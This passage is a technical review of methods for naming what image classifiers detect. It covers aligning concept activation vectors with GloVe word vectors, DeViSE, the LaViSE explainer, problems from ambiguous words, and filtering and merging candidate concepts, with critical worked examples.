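Using the mappings, Arendsen and colleagues scored photographs for words that are not Broden concepts and again ranked the words by Kendall's τ. "Outcrop" and "archipelago" ranked highest, both at 0.54, followed closely by "uninhabited", "wilderness", "rocky" and "foothills". "Refrigerated" (−0.52) and "expressway" (−0.51) ranked lowest. Most of the top words fit the earlier result that people prefer rugged, natural scenery. The rankings also included words with no obvious link to scenery, such as "bass" (0.50), whose nearest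 Broden concept was "guitar", and "profits" (−0.48), which appeared because GloVe's vector for "net" reflects the word's financial meaning.

Arendsen and colleagues judged each word by looking at its highest-scoring photographs. Those for "outcrop" mainly showed rock formations near the coast, those for "thatched" showed buildings with thatched roofs, and those for "arctic" showed snowy scenes with water. The nearest Broden concept to "arctic" was "ocean", and its photographs also differed from those for "snow", so the word had apparently moved to a sensible place between the two. However, the researchers examined only a few photographs per word, and they acknowledge that people may see in them what they expect to see.

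The correlations of neighbouring words show more clearly what the alignment adds. An analyst could have skipped it and simply given each new word the score of its nearest Broden concept. All the neighbours of "cottage" would then have had the same correlation with the ratings. In the shared space, they differed widely:

| Broden concept | Neighbouring words |
|---|---|
| cottage (0.08) | ranch (0.28), thatched (0.20), farmhouse (0.06), bungalow (−0.34) |
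| driveway (−0.25) | gravel (0.21), porch (−0.33), walkway (−0.39), sidewalks (−0.41) |
| canyon (0.48) | wilderness (0.52), foothills (0.52), mountains (0.50), springs (0.43) |

People plausibly like thatched cottages more than bungalows, and gravel tracks more than sidewalks. If so, the word vectors supplied distinctions that the Broden labels lack. But the only evidence for these differences is that they are plausible, because nobody trained a CAV for "thatched" or "bungalow" on real pictures to see whether it gave similar scores.

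A high correlation also does not mean that the photographs contain what the word names. "Coral" reached 0.49, although ScenicOrNot has no pictures of coral. The photographs that scored highest for "coral" showed beaches and rocky shores. An analyst who read only the ranking could wrongly conclude that coral makes British landscapes more beautiful.

### Why the new words have larger correlations

The best new word had a τ of 0.54 and the best Broden concept had 0.47, but the two rankings used different photographs, so the higher value may not mean that the alignment found better explanations than the labelled dataset. For the new words, Arendsen and colleagues used only photographs with an average rating below 2 or above 7, which excluded those near the average of 4.43.

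Omitting photographs with middling ratings usually increases τ, because the most and least scenic photographs are easier to put in the right order than two middling ones. In the earlier example, two of the six photographs had ratings of 4 and 5. Without those two, the "cliff" scores are 0, −1, 1 and 3, and five of the six remaining pairs are concordant. The correlation rises from 0.33 to 0.67, although the concept and its scores have not changed.

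Statisticians know this effect from other fields. *How to Enhance the Power to Detect Brain–Behavior Correlations With Limited Resources* recommends choosing people with extreme scores for expensive brain studies because this makes real correlations easier to detect. It also warns that this selection inflates the size of any nonzero correlation, while a true correlation of zero stays at zero on average. The selection is therefore a reasonable way to search for candidate concepts, but the resulting figures are not comparable with those from the full range of photographs.

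Some Broden concepts have a score in both rankings. The score for "ocean" rose from 0.40 to 0.479, an increase larger than the gap between "canyon" and "outcrop" in the two lists. "Canyon" rose only from 0.47 to 0.479. The two scores for a concept also come from different spaces, so the choice of photographs may not explain the whole change.

A fairer comparison uses the second set of figures for both, which puts "outcrop" ahead of "canyon" and "ocean" by about 0.06. Even this lead may be partly luck, because Arendsen and colleagues ranked about two thousand new words, and the highest of so many imprecise figures is likely to be an overestimate. They could have checked this by using half of the photographs to choose the words and the other half to compute the correlations.

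### How much of the vocabulary the search covered

The word mapping applies to any word vector, so in principle the alignment gives access to what Arendsen and colleagues call "entire dictionaries of concepts". But the search they report seems to have covered only the words used to build the alignment, which were the matched concepts and their ten nearest neighbours. They total 2,548 words, or about 0.6% of GloVe's 400,000-word vocabulary. Every new word in their rankings appears beside a Broden concept close to it in meaning, such as "expressway" beside "highway".

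This restriction keeps the candidates near the points used to fit the mapping, where it is most reliable. It also avoids ranking all 400,000 words, which include names, numbers and many words that describe nothing visible. But it limits what the method can discover. If an analyst forgot to include any concept related to weather, the method would probably not suggest "fog" or "drizzle", because neither word would be among the ten nearest neighbours of anything on the list. The choice of concepts therefore still matters, though less than before. The method can suggest "outcrop" to an analyst who did not think of it, but only if someone has labelled pictures of a related concept, such as islets.

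One could extend the search by projecting the whole vocabulary and discarding words that are too far from any matched concept, or by adding the neighbours of promising words to the list in rounds. Either method would produce more candidates to check by hand.

### Ratings and classifier decisions

ImageNet has no "scenic" class, and Arendsen and colleagues used the ResNet50 only to turn photographs into activations. They did not use its class scores or train it to predict ratings. They correlated concepts with ratings from ScenicOrNot's volunteers, so the study explains human ratings more than it explains a classifier's decisions.

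The difference matters because a network may not use all the information in its activations, as VGG-16's misclassified images suggested. If "cliff" scores follow human ratings, then the activations contain something about cliffs and people like photographs that have it, but a classifier may still not use cliffs to choose a class.

An analyst could apply the same procedure to a target classifier by using its activations and replacing the human ratings with the classifier's score for some class. A high τ would then show that photographs with more of the concept tend to receive higher scores for that class. This would still be a correlation, so the analyst would need to test the proposed words on the classifier.

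### The reviewers' objections

In the reviews, which the journal published with the authors' replies, one of the three reviewers strongly disagreed with any suggestion of cause and effect, asking whether "a landscape is more beautiful because it contains a mountain." Photographs also differ in composition, contrast and light, and the study did not control for these. In this reviewer's opinion, the paper really showed how to extend the vocabulary of landscape photography, and its claims about beauty were weaker.

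In their reply, Arendsen and colleagues agreed that the way someone takes a photograph affects its rating. They said they wanted to study the beauty of the place itself, and that looking only at concepts in the scene would filter out the photographer's choices and passing conditions such as light. They also agreed that their aim was to expand the vocabulary, not to give a complete account of beauty.

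The filtering argument is not convincing. If people photograph mountains mostly on clear days, the "mountain" score will correlate with good light, and restricting the analysis to concepts will not separate the two. The concepts are also not all properties of a place. The ten Broden concepts with the highest correlations include "smeared" (0.39), a texture that may well reflect mist, blur or soft light.

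Other studies of British scenery also show why the correlation of −0.39 for "building" should not be read as the effect of adding a building. Seresinhe, Preis and Moat (2017), in *Using deep learning to quantify the beauty of outdoor places*, found that castles and viaducts are associated with higher ratings and grass with lower ones. The finding stated in the title of *The scenicness of historic buildings rivals that of natural features* (2025) comes from photographs of English urban areas. The correlation for "building" covers both cathedrals and car parks, and ordinary modern buildings are probably far more common in the photographs.

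Two reviewers asked for a comparison with other methods. Arendsen and colleagues replied that they knew of no earlier method for the same task, since existing methods needed a person to guide the search, relied on descriptions of each image, or found groups of images without naming them. They called their own method the simplest possible baseline and said their quantitative and qualitative results showed that the discovered concepts were correct.

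They were right that no published method was directly comparable, but they could have compared the alignment with simpler procedures of their own. They could have given each word the score of its nearest Broden concept. They could also have shuffled the 302 matches, so that "mountain" is paired with the CAV for "refrigerator", and checked how many sensible words still appeared. The quantitative results they mention do not replace these comparisons, because a correlation with scenicness does not show that a word describes the photographs correctly, and "profits" correlated almost as strongly as "expressway".

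They could also have tested the alignment directly by fitting it to, say, 250 of the matched concepts and checking whether the other 52 words landed near their own CAVs. Murphy and Brostow ran this kind of test with 120 held-out classes. Testing the alignment this way would have required no new pictures or ratings, and it would have shown how often the method places words correctly when the answer is known.

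## Training a network to translate image features into words

Manifold alignment fits its mappings to a few hundred matched concepts, each with only one CAV. An analyst with many labelled pictures can instead leave the target classifier unchanged and train a small network, the explainer, to turn its activations into word vectors. For each image, the explainer takes in the classifier's activation and outputs a vector of the same length as the word vectors, and the analyst looks up the words whose vectors are closest to it. Training uses only the words that label a probe dataset, but the output can be close to any word in the vocabulary.

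### Zero-shot recognition

Researchers first used this approach for zero-shot recognition, the labelling of pictures from classes that were missing from the training images. An ordinary classifier can't do this because it has outputs only for the classes it knows. In *DeViSE* (2013), Frome, Corrado and colleagues replaced the last layer of an ImageNet classifier with a linear mapping that turned the network's 4,096-number activation into a skip-gram vector of 500 or 1,000 numbers. They had trained the word vectors on 5.4 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of about 155,000 terms that included phrases such as "tiger shark".

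Suppose the training pictures include tiger sharks, bull sharks and blue sharks, but no oceanic whitetip sharks. A whitetip looks like the other sharks, so the mapping should send a photograph of one to the same part of the word embedding space. The term "oceanic whitetip shark" is already there, because Wikipedia uses it in similar contexts to the other sharks' names. The system therefore has a chance of choosing that term over an unrelated one such as "nuclear submarine".

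On the 1,000 classes it was trained on, the system's first guess was right 54.9% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the ordinary classifier. Frome and colleagues then tested it on 1,589 new classes that were close to the training classes in ImageNet's hierarchy. The first guess was right 6.0% of the time, compared with about 0.06% for random guessing, and the right label was among the first 20 guesses 36.4% of the time. With all 20,841 new classes as candidates, accuracy fell to 0.8% for the first guess and 6.0% for the first 20.

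In these tests, the system could choose only among new classes. When the 1,000 training classes were also candidates, its first-guess accuracy on the 1,589 new classes fell from 6.0% to 0.8%, so it was strongly biased towards labels it had trained on. This is a problem for concept discovery, because the analyst wants new words and the known labels are usually among the candidates.

Frome and colleagues also found that training the network to minimise the distance between its output and the right word's vector gave about half the accuracy of an objective that compared right and wrong words. They argue that this is because looking up the nearest word is a ranking problem, and an output can be close to the right word but still closer to a wrong one.

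### Training the LaViSE explainer

DeViSE was designed to recognise objects, so the later stages of its training also adjusted the image network, which typically raised accuracy by one to three percentage points. An analyst who wants to explain a network can't adjust it, because the explanation would then describe a different network. In *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Latent Visual-Semantic Filter Attention*, Yang, Kim and Joo (2022) introduced LaViSE (Latent Visual Semantic Explainer), which keeps the target classifier fixed and trains only the explainer. It describes single filters and doesn't require the classifier's original training data.

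The explainer learns from a probe dataset in which people have marked where each concept appears. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a car. The target classifier processes the whole photograph, and one of its late layers produces a response map for every filter. To train the explainer on "dog", the program shrinks the outline of the dog to the size of these maps and sets every map value outside the outline to zero. The explainer receives the masked maps and is trained to output the GloVe vector for "dog". The program then does the same for the car. If the dataset has boxes instead of outlines, everything inside the box counts as the concept, and if it has only labels for whole images, nothing is masked.

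Masking doesn't completely remove the influence of the surroundings. Each position in a deep layer's map depends on a large area of the photograph, so the values inside the dog's outline may also reflect the grass around it.

The training objective is a version of DeViSE's hinge rank loss. If v̂ is the explainer's output, v_t the vector for the right word and v_c the vector for a wrong one, then

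loss = sum over all wrong words of max(0, 1 − v_t · v̂ + v_c · v̂)

The wrong words are all the other labels in the probe dataset. Word vectors are scaled to length 1, so if the output is too, each dot product is a cosine similarity. Suppose the output has a similarity of 0.6 to "dog" and 0.2 to "car". Then "car" adds max(0, 1 − 0.6 + 0.2) = 0.6 to the loss. If training raises the similarity to "dog" to 0.9 and lowers that to "car" to −0.2, the sum in the brackets is −0.1 and "car" adds nothing.

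The 1 in the formula is the margin, the amount by which the output's similarity to the right word must exceed its similarity to each wrong word for the loss to be zero. DeViSE used a margin of 0.1, so similarities of 0.6 and 0.2 would give a loss of zero. A margin of 1 is very hard to meet when words have similar meanings. If the vectors for "cup" and "mug" have a cosine similarity of 0.7 and the explainer outputs the vector for "cup" exactly, the loss from "mug" is still 1 − 1 + 0.7 = 0.7, which is more than in the example with the dog and the car. Training can reduce this loss by pushing the output away from "mug", but this also makes it somewhat less similar to "cup". The dissimilarity graph in manifold alignment has a similar effect.

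### Describing a single filter

To find words for a single filter after training, Yang and colleagues use a method called filter attention. Before running the explainer, they multiply each filter's map by the cosine similarity between that map and the target filter's map. They found that keeping only the target filter's map and setting all the others to zero worked very poorly, perhaps because many filters represent a concept jointly.

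For example, suppose the maps have four positions and the target filter's responses are (0, 0, 3, 4). A filter with responses (0, 0, 4, 3) is active in the same places. The dot product of the two maps is 24 and both have length 5, so the similarity is 0.96 and the second filter keeps 96% of its strength. A filter with responses (5, 0, 0, 0) is active elsewhere, so its similarity is 0 and it contributes nothing.

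The program does this for the images that activate the target filter most strongly. For each image, it lists the words closest to the explainer's output, and then ranks the words by how many lists they appear in. A word that fits only one unusual photograph therefore ends up near the bottom. Yang and colleagues report that using 5 to 25 images works well and that the number of words per image makes little difference. For one filter, the top words were "laptop", "computer" and "screen".

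A drawback of filter attention is that the words describe everything the network detects where the target filter is active, not necessarily what that filter itself detects. If a filter responds to the colour green and is active mostly on lawns, other filters that respond to grass will have similar maps. The explainer may then output "grass" for a filter that would respond just as strongly to a green car.

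### Comparison with Network Dissection

Yang and colleagues compared LaViSE with Network Dissection by asking online workers to rate the words each method produced. For each filter, at least three workers looked at 15 images with the most active regions highlighted. The table gives the average score for each method's first word, on a scale from 0 to 1. Places365 is a collection of photographs of scenes. MS COCO contains more than 200,000 everyday scenes with outlines for 80 kinds of object, and Visual Genome has boxes for 1,208 kinds of object after cleaning. Layer 4 is the last of ResNet's four groups of layers.

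| Target classifier | Trained on | Probe dataset | Network Dissection | LaViSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, layer 4 | Places365 | Broden | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-18, layer 4 | MS COCO | MS COCO | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| ResNet-50, layer 4 | MS COCO | MS COCO | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50, layer 4 | ImageNet | Visual Genome | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| ResNet-50, layer 3 | ImageNet | Visual Genome | 0.20 | 0.26 |

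LaViSE scored higher every time, but its lead was smallest with Broden, the dataset designed for Network Dissection. When workers compared the two methods' words side by side in the Broden test, they preferred LaViSE's 42% of the time and Network Dissection's 26%. LaViSE's larger leads with the other datasets may be partly because those datasets suit Network Dissection less well. MS COCO has only 80 labels for it to choose from. Visual Genome has more labels than Broden, but its boxes include background, which makes the overlap between a box and a filter's active region a less accurate measure.

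The ratings may also favour general words. Network Dissection labelled one filter "greenhouse" and another "aqueduct", while LaViSE labelled them "plant" and "bridge". A worker who sees 15 highlighted patches can accept "plant" whether the filter responds to greenhouses in particular or to any greenery.

The researchers also ran the explainer on whole, unmasked images, so that the filter affected the result only through the choice of images. On MS COCO with ResNet-18, this version scored 0.66, almost as high as the full method's 0.70 and far above Network Dissection's 0.42. Most of LaViSE's lead over Network Dissection in that test therefore comes from describing the images well rather than from isolating what the filter does. The ImageNet tests are better evidence for filter attention. With ResNet-50 and Visual Genome, the whole-image version scored only 0.10 at layer 4. A version that kept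 only the regions where the target filter was most active scored 0.37, and filter attention scored 0.46.

### Earlier layers and new words

Yang and colleagues also measured performance without human raters. They treated a label as correct for a filter if the region marked with that label overlapped the filter's active region by more than Network Dissection's threshold. They then measured recall, the proportion of correct labels that appear among the words LaViSE lists. They used Visual Genome to train a separate explainer for each layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50.

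| Layer | Recall with 5 words | Recall with 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.226 | 0.373 |
| 3 | 0.110 | 0.207 |
| 2 | 0.086 | 0.181 |
| 1 | 0.042 | 0.092 |

The decline fits the results of the 2 vs. 2 tests, in which activations tended to agree better with word vectors in deeper layers. Early layers respond to edges, colours and simple textures, and Visual Genome's labels are mostly names of objects. The low recall at layer 1 therefore doesn't show that no words could describe those filters, only that object names rarely do. (With five words, an untrained network scored 0.009.)

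To test whether the explainer can propose words it was not trained on, Yang and colleagues trained it on a random 70% of the Visual Genome categories and held out the other 30%, about 360 categories. It found some of them, and recall for the held-out categories rose steadily as the share used in training increased from 10% to 70%. The landscape study lacked this kind of test. When the researchers applied an explainer trained in this way to politicians' Facebook photographs, it produced lists such as "car, driver, vehicle, bus, truck" and "table, plate, tray, kitchen, dish", some of which included words from outside the training categories.

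The test was easier than a real search, however, because many of the categories in a random 30% will have close relatives in the other 70%, as "mug" is close to "cup". DeViSE's accuracy fell sharply when the new classes were further from the training classes, although the number of candidates also increased. The candidates in the Visual Genome test were also limited to the dataset's own categories. For other uses, Yang and colleagues' code comes with a list of entities from which the program draws new concepts. As in the landscape study, someone has to narrow the vocabulary first.

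### Gender differences in MS COCO

One use of LaViSE is to look for biases in a collection of photographs when nobody knows in advance what to look for. Yang and colleagues divided MS COCO's photographs of people by gender, using existing annotations, and trained a ResNet-18 to tell the two groups apart. They then used LaViSE to describe its filters. For each filter, they counted the photographs that activated it strongly and calculated

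gender ratio = photographs of men / (photographs of men + photographs of women)

A ratio of 0.75 means the filter was strongly active on three photographs of men for every photograph of a woman. If several filters had the same description, the researchers averaged their ratios.

They checked the results against MS COCO's object labels. For example, the ratio for filters described as "tennis" should be close to the ratio among photographs labelled "tennis racket". They report a high correlation between the two sets of ratios. The method also found large gender differences for "food" and "white", which are not MS COCO categories, so an analyst using only the labels could not have looked them up.

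A word like "white" still requires interpretation. LaViSE's other words for that filter were "baseball" and "sleeve", but the filter was also active on people who were not playing baseball. It might respond to white clothing, sports uniforms or both. The comparison with MS COCO's labels can't determine which, because MS COCO has no label for "white". The check is therefore limited to words that an analyst could have tested without LaViSE.

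Yang and colleagues found that male politicians' photographs tended to show large crowds, while female politicians' photographs showed more signs of the kind people carry at protests. They suggest that the crowds signal competence and popularity, and that the signs communicate trustworthiness and an interest in social welfare. The filter counts are evidence of the difference in content, but not of what the politicians meant to communicate.

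### Choosing between an explainer and manifold alignment

The explainer needs far more labelled data than the small sets of pictures from which Arendsen and colleagues trained their CAVs. The cleaned version of Visual Genome has 106,215 images with bounding boxes, and each category appears in at least 100 training images. Because the explainer trains on many examples of every concept, one wrong label harms it less than one bad CAV harms the alignment. Both mappings must be refitted for each new classifier, since activations differ between networks.

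Other methods for describing filters have different requirements. According to *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), MILAN learned to write phrases from people's descriptions of 20,000 neurons. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) needs neither labelled concepts nor training because it uses the image–text model CLIP. According to *LINE* (2026), methods like CLIP-Dissect still need the user to supply candidate words. LINE instead has a large language model write the descriptions freely.

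Another difference is that the landscape study's correlations apply to a whole task, whereas LaViSE gives each filter a short list of words. The last group of layers in ResNet50 ends with 2,048 filters, so an analyst who wants to know why the network labeled an image "zebra" would have 2,048 lists and would still have to find out which filters affect the "zebra" score. LaViSE is more useful to someone who has already found an important filter and wants to know what it responds to.

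### Knowledge that the explainer adds

An explainer with several layers can learn more complicated rules than a linear mapping, but some of its output may come from its own training instead of the target classifier. Researchers who train small networks to read information out of language models have the same problem. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They also give the small network a control task with randomly assigned answers, which it can solve only by memorising them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If the two accuracies are similar, success on the real task is weak evidence about the model under study.

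A suitable control for an explainer would be to shuffle the word vectors among the labels, pairing pictures of dogs with the vector for "lamp" and pictures of lamps with the vector for "bridge". Frome and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2013, replacing DeViSE's word vectors with random ones. Accuracy on the 1,000 training classes fell only from 53.2% to 52.4% with 500-dimensional vectors, and from 54.9% to 50.5% with 1,000-dimensional vectors. A network can therefore learn almost any set of vectors as names for classes it already separates, so an explainer's success on its training labels is very weak evidence that the image-feature and word-vector spaces share structure.

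The real word vectors helped much more when the first guess was wrong. With 500 dimensions, 34% of the top 20 guesses were close to the true class in ImageNet's hierarchy, compared with 25% for random vectors. The random vectors also did much worse on new classes. Performance on held-out words is therefore the measure to use when judging an explainer.

Collell and Moens (2018), in *Do Neural Network Cross-Modal Mappings Really Bridge Modalities?*, trained many networks to map images to word vectors and the reverse, and found that neighbourhoods in the output consistently resembled those in the input more than those in the target. For an explainer, this is partly reassuring, because it suggests that the output still reflects how the classifier arranges images. But it is also a weakness, because two things that look alike may receive similar words even if their meanings are unrelated.

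The clearest evidence that an explainer can substitute its own knowledge comes from language models. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) studied methods in which a second language model describes the first one's activations in words. On a standard set of factual questions, the best of these methods averaged 64% with one model, and the same model also averaged 64% when it received only the original text and no activations. The researchers then taught the second model facts about invented people that the first model had never encountered. When given the first model's activations, the second model still gave the taught answers 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the question and the method. A faithful description of the first model could not have contained these facts, although some of the answers may have been lucky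 guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers.

The word vectors in LaViSE's explainer contain associations between words, although the explainer is much simpler than a language model and can't reproduce facts about people. Yang and colleagues motivate the method with a probe dataset that has the label "football" but not "stadium" or "referee", which are likely to be in the same pictures. GloVe places "referee" near "football" because the words occur together in text. An explainer that detects a football may therefore list "referee" for a photograph without one, and an analyst could mistake the word for a newly found concept. The analyst can check for this by running the explainer on pictures of footballs without people, and by comparing its new words with the nearest GloVe neighbours of the probe dataset's labels.

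## Removing ambiguous and non-visual words

Some of the words that the alignment proposed for the landscape photographs made no sense. Arendsen and colleagues traced most of these failures to two causes. Either the word vector represented a different sense of the word from the one pictured, or the photographs did not show what the word names. A better word vector can fix only the first problem, so an analyst should identify the cause before trying to repair a word.

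### Words with the wrong meaning

The alignment depends on matched concepts, and Arendsen and colleagues matched them by spelling. For several Broden concepts, the word with the right spelling had the wrong meaning:

| Concept | Meaning in Broden | Some of its nearest words in GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| net | a volleyball net, for example | profits, earnings, revenue |
| bush | a shrub | republicans, democrats, president |
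| rock | stone | punk, band, pop |
| coach | a vehicle | football, team, players |

These neighbours then became candidate concepts. "Singer" had a correlation of 0.28 with scenicness, and "punk" had −0.17. The ten new words with the lowest correlations included "supported", which came from "bush", and "closed", which came from "shed", probably because financial news often reports that shares shed value and closed lower.

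This happens because GloVe has only one vector per spelling. *Efficient Non-parametric Estimation of Multiple Embeddings per Word in Vector Space* (Neelakantan, Shankar and colleagues, 2015) describes such a vector as roughly the average of the word's meanings. Suppose a two-dimensional space has plants along (1, 0) and politics along (0, 1), and that 10% of the occurrences of "bush" are about plants and the rest are about politics. The average is (0.1, 0.9), which has a cosine similarity of 0.11 to "shrub" and 0.99 to "republicans". With an even split, both similarities would be 0.71. *Probabilistic FastText for Multi-Sense Word Embeddings* (2018) reports a real case, in which both "lava-rock" and "rock-pop" are among the closest words to a single vector for "rock".

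An averaged vector also distorts the positions of other words. Two words that are each close to "plant" can't be very far from each other, so "pollen" and "refinery" end up closer together than their meanings justify.

Hascoet, Ariki and Takiguchi (2019), in *On zero-shot recognition of generic objects*, found that half of ImageNet's labels also name another concept in WordNet, a database of the senses of English words. "Cairn", for example, means both a pile of stones and a breed of dog, but the words with the nearest vectors all relate to stones and monuments. Zero-shot recognition accuracy was poor on classes named by a secondary meaning of their label.

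Li and colleagues mapped image activations to vectors from language models and measured how much ambiguity matters. For each image class, they checked whether the right word was among the 100 nearest, out of about 79,000. With a ResNet and their largest language model, it was among them 57.2% of the time for words with one meaning, 39.6% for words with two or three, and 25.4% for words with four or more. The rate was also low, at 24.7%, for words among the 10,000 most frequent, perhaps because common words tend to have more meanings.

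Hascoet and colleagues found the opposite for frequency, with rare words doing worse. The studies probably describe different ends of the frequency range. A third of the ImageNet labels they examined appear fewer than 50 times in Wikipedia, too few to learn a good word vector, whereas a large language model is trained on far more text. An analyst using GloVe should therefore be suspicious of very rare words as well as ambiguous ones.

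### How a wrong match spoils the alignment

A wrong match can do more damage than adding a few silly candidates. The word vector for "bush" is near "republicans" and "democrats", so aligning the CAV for "bush" with it also moves pictures of shrubs towards political words.

An ambiguous word can also worsen the mapping for other concepts. Suppose the CAVs for "tree", "grass" and "bush" are all at 1 on a line, because the three look alike, and the mapping can only multiply them by one number. The word vectors for "tree" and "grass" are also at 1, but the one for "bush" is at −2, near the names of politicians. Without "bush", the best multiplier is 1, which maps "tree" and "grass" exactly onto their word vectors. With "bush", the multiplier that minimises the total squared distance is 0, which maps all three CAVs to 0, away from every word vector. The real alignment has many more dimensions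 and matches, so one error does less harm, but it still affects the mapping used for every photograph.

Arendsen and colleagues found that after the alignment, the photographs closest to "bush" no longer showed bushes, although Broden has labelled pictures of them. But "rock" kept its geological meaning. Its neighbours in GloVe include "rocks", while the ten listed for "bush" include no plants, so the vector for "rock" may have retained more of that sense. The researchers give these words as examples and do not report how many of the 302 matches were wrong.

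### Words for things that the photographs do not show

"Console" had a correlation of −0.48 with scenicness. The Broden images that scored highest for it were reasonable, so the word's meaning was not the problem. But ScenicOrNot contains only outdoor scenes, and its highest-scoring photographs showed shopfronts, which Arendsen and colleagues suggest are the closest thing to a console there. A concept score ranks every photograph, so some photograph always comes first, even if none contains the concept.

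The same thing happened with "staircase", a Broden concept with its own labelled images. Its top Broden images showed staircases, but its top ScenicOrNot images mostly showed buildings. This error can occur with any CAV, with or without word vectors.

Comparing the top images from the two collections helps to identify why the target photographs do not fit a word. If the probe dataset's images do fit, the target photographs probably do not contain what the word names. If neither set fits, the word vector may have the wrong meaning. The check is inconclusive for a word such as "brakes", which neither collection shows clearly. The top images for "brakes" were of streets and cars, which suggests that the meaning was roughly right.

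### Keeping only words that a classifier can learn

The landscape study discarded inaccurate CAVs before the alignment but had no similar test for the words the alignment produced. *Automatic Concept Discovery from Parallel Text and Visual Corpora* (Sun, Gan and Nevatia, 2015) had already described such a test, which keeps a term only if a classifier can learn to recognise it from images.

Their terms came from Flickr 8k, a collection of 8,000 photographs with five written descriptions each. From the descriptions of 6,000 training photographs, a program extracted single words and grammatically linked pairs such as "white horse" and "ride horse". It reduced words to their basic forms, so that "horses" counted as "horse", and dropped terms that occurred fewer than five times, which left 5,309 terms.

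For each term, the researchers took the photographs whose descriptions contained it and a random sample of other photographs. They trained a linear classifier on half of these, using activations from a pretrained network, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves. They measured the classifier's average precision, which is high when it ranks photographs with the term near the top of the test images. At each photograph with the term, one calculates the fraction of photographs up to that point in the ranking that have it, then averages these fractions. If three photographs have the term and they rank first, third and sixth, the fractions are 1, 2/3 and 1/2, and the average precision is 0.72.

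Sun and colleagues removed every term that scored below 0.15, which left 2,877. The filter removed "play" but kept "play tennis", because playing in general has no typical appearance. It also removed "real", "Mexican" and "red bench", though it kept "bench". On the larger Flickr 30k collection, the same threshold reduced 9,742 terms to 4,158.

A fixed threshold favors common terms, because a classifier that guesses at random has an average precision about equal to the share of test images that have the term. The researchers mention using 1,000 random images as negative examples. With that number, a term with 200 photographs would score about 0.17 by chance and pass, while a term with ten would score about 0.01 and have only five photographs to learn from in each half. Comparing each term's score with its own chance level would be fairer.

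The landscape study's words are also hard to screen because nobody has labelled pictures of them. An analyst could collect pictures with a search engine. *Using Sentences as Semantic Representations in Large Scale Zero-Shot Learning* (Le Cacheux, Le Borgne and Crucianu, 2020) gathered the top 100 Flickr images for each of 4,059 words, more words than the landscape study searched. But a classifier might well learn "profits" from pictures of charts and coins, so passing the filter would show only that a word has a typical appearance. The analyst would still need to check whether a CAV trained on those pictures matches the position that the alignment gave the word.

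### Merging near-synonyms

Many of the remaining terms are synonyms, such as "ride bicycle" and "ride bike". Sun and colleagues merge terms that are similar in both images and text.

To measure the visual similarity of two terms, they apply the classifier for one term to the photographs of the other and take the median score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They do the same in the other direction and keep the lower of the two results, S_v. The word similarity, S_w, is the cosine similarity of the terms' skip-gram vectors, using the average vector for a term with two words. The combined similarity is

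S = S_v^λ · S_w^(1−λ)

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.6, two terms with a visual similarity of 0.9 and a word similarity of 0.4 have a combined similarity of 0.9^0.6 × 0.4^0.4 = 0.94 × 0.69, or about 0.65. An ordinary weighted average would give 0.70. The difference is larger when one similarity is very low. If the word similarity were 0.01, the formula would give 0.15 and the weighted average 0.54. Terms that look alike but have unrelated meanings therefore tend to stay apart.

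Spectral clustering then groups the terms so that similarities are high within groups and low between them. The researchers set the number of groups at 1,200, so each has 2.4 terms on average.

The paper contradicts itself about λ. In the formula, λ = 0 leaves only word similarity and λ = 1 leaves only visual similarity. But when Sun and colleagues discuss their example groups, they write that λ = 0 ignores word similarity and that word similarity dominates at λ = 1. The examples fit either description, because the pairs grouped at λ = 1 ("skyscraper" with "church" and "wedding" with "birthday") could result from similar pictures or from similar words. Elsewhere, the researchers twice call λ the weight of visual similarity, so the formula is probably right and the discussion of the examples wrong. If the exponents were swapped, the pair in the calculation above would have a similarity of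 0.55 instead of 0.65. Anyone reusing λ = 0.6 should check which version their software implements.

Merging can also hide differences that matter in an explanation. One group contained "jersey", "red jersey" and "orange jersey", and another contained "swimming", "diving" and "pool". If a classifier depends on the second group, an analyst can't tell whether it responds to the activity or the water. "German" and "German Shepherd" also formed a group, because the two always occurred together in the descriptions.

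There is some evidence that the resulting vocabulary describes pictures well. For 1,000 photographs from MS COCO, human judges preferred tags from the discovered concepts 64.1% of the time and tags from ImageNet's 1,000 class names 22.9% of the time. But this compares two whole vocabularies, and the discovered concepts came from people's descriptions of everyday photographs, so it doesn't show how much the filter or the merging contributed.

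### Screening without labelled pictures

Newer methods replace the trained classifiers with an image–text model, which can score any phrase against any picture. *Concept Bottleneck with Visual Concept Filtering for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) computes a phrase's score for many unlabelled images and takes the standard deviation. A phrase that scores about the same on every image probably describes nothing visible. For photographs of skin disease, scores varied the most for "dark brown or black mole with irregular borders", and "may not become apparent for years" was among the phrases whose scores varied the least.

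Adding this measure to an existing selection method raised accuracy from 36.5% to 53.2% when the classifier had one labelled image per disease, but only from 80.8% to 81.0% with the full dataset. High variation also does not guarantee relevance, since "nose, ears, lips, and hands" was in the top five.

The measure gave similar improvements when ordinary ImageNet photographs replaced the skin images. For concept discovery, though, the choice of images should matter. How much a word's score varies across a broad collection indicates whether the word is visual. A low score on every target photograph suggests that none of them shows what the word names. "Console" would probably pass the check on the broad collection but fail the one on landscapes. *V2C-CBM* (2025) also uses unlabelled images to discard words that match no image well and words that are rarely among the best matches.

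Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, combine several filters. A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first scores an image for a list of named concepts and then computes the class from those scores alone. The language model GPT-3 proposed 177 concepts for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and the researchers reduced the list in five steps:

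| Filter | Examples removed | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|
| Longer than 30 characters | "feline features (e.g., whiskers, ears)" | 174 |
| Too similar to a class name | "a cat", "vehicle" | 164 |
| Too similar to another concept | "the ocean" (kept "the sea") | 154 |
| Low image–text scores on the training images | "a mechanic", "legs" | 147 |
| Not learned accurately by the model | "a coffee mug", "a wheel" | 142 |

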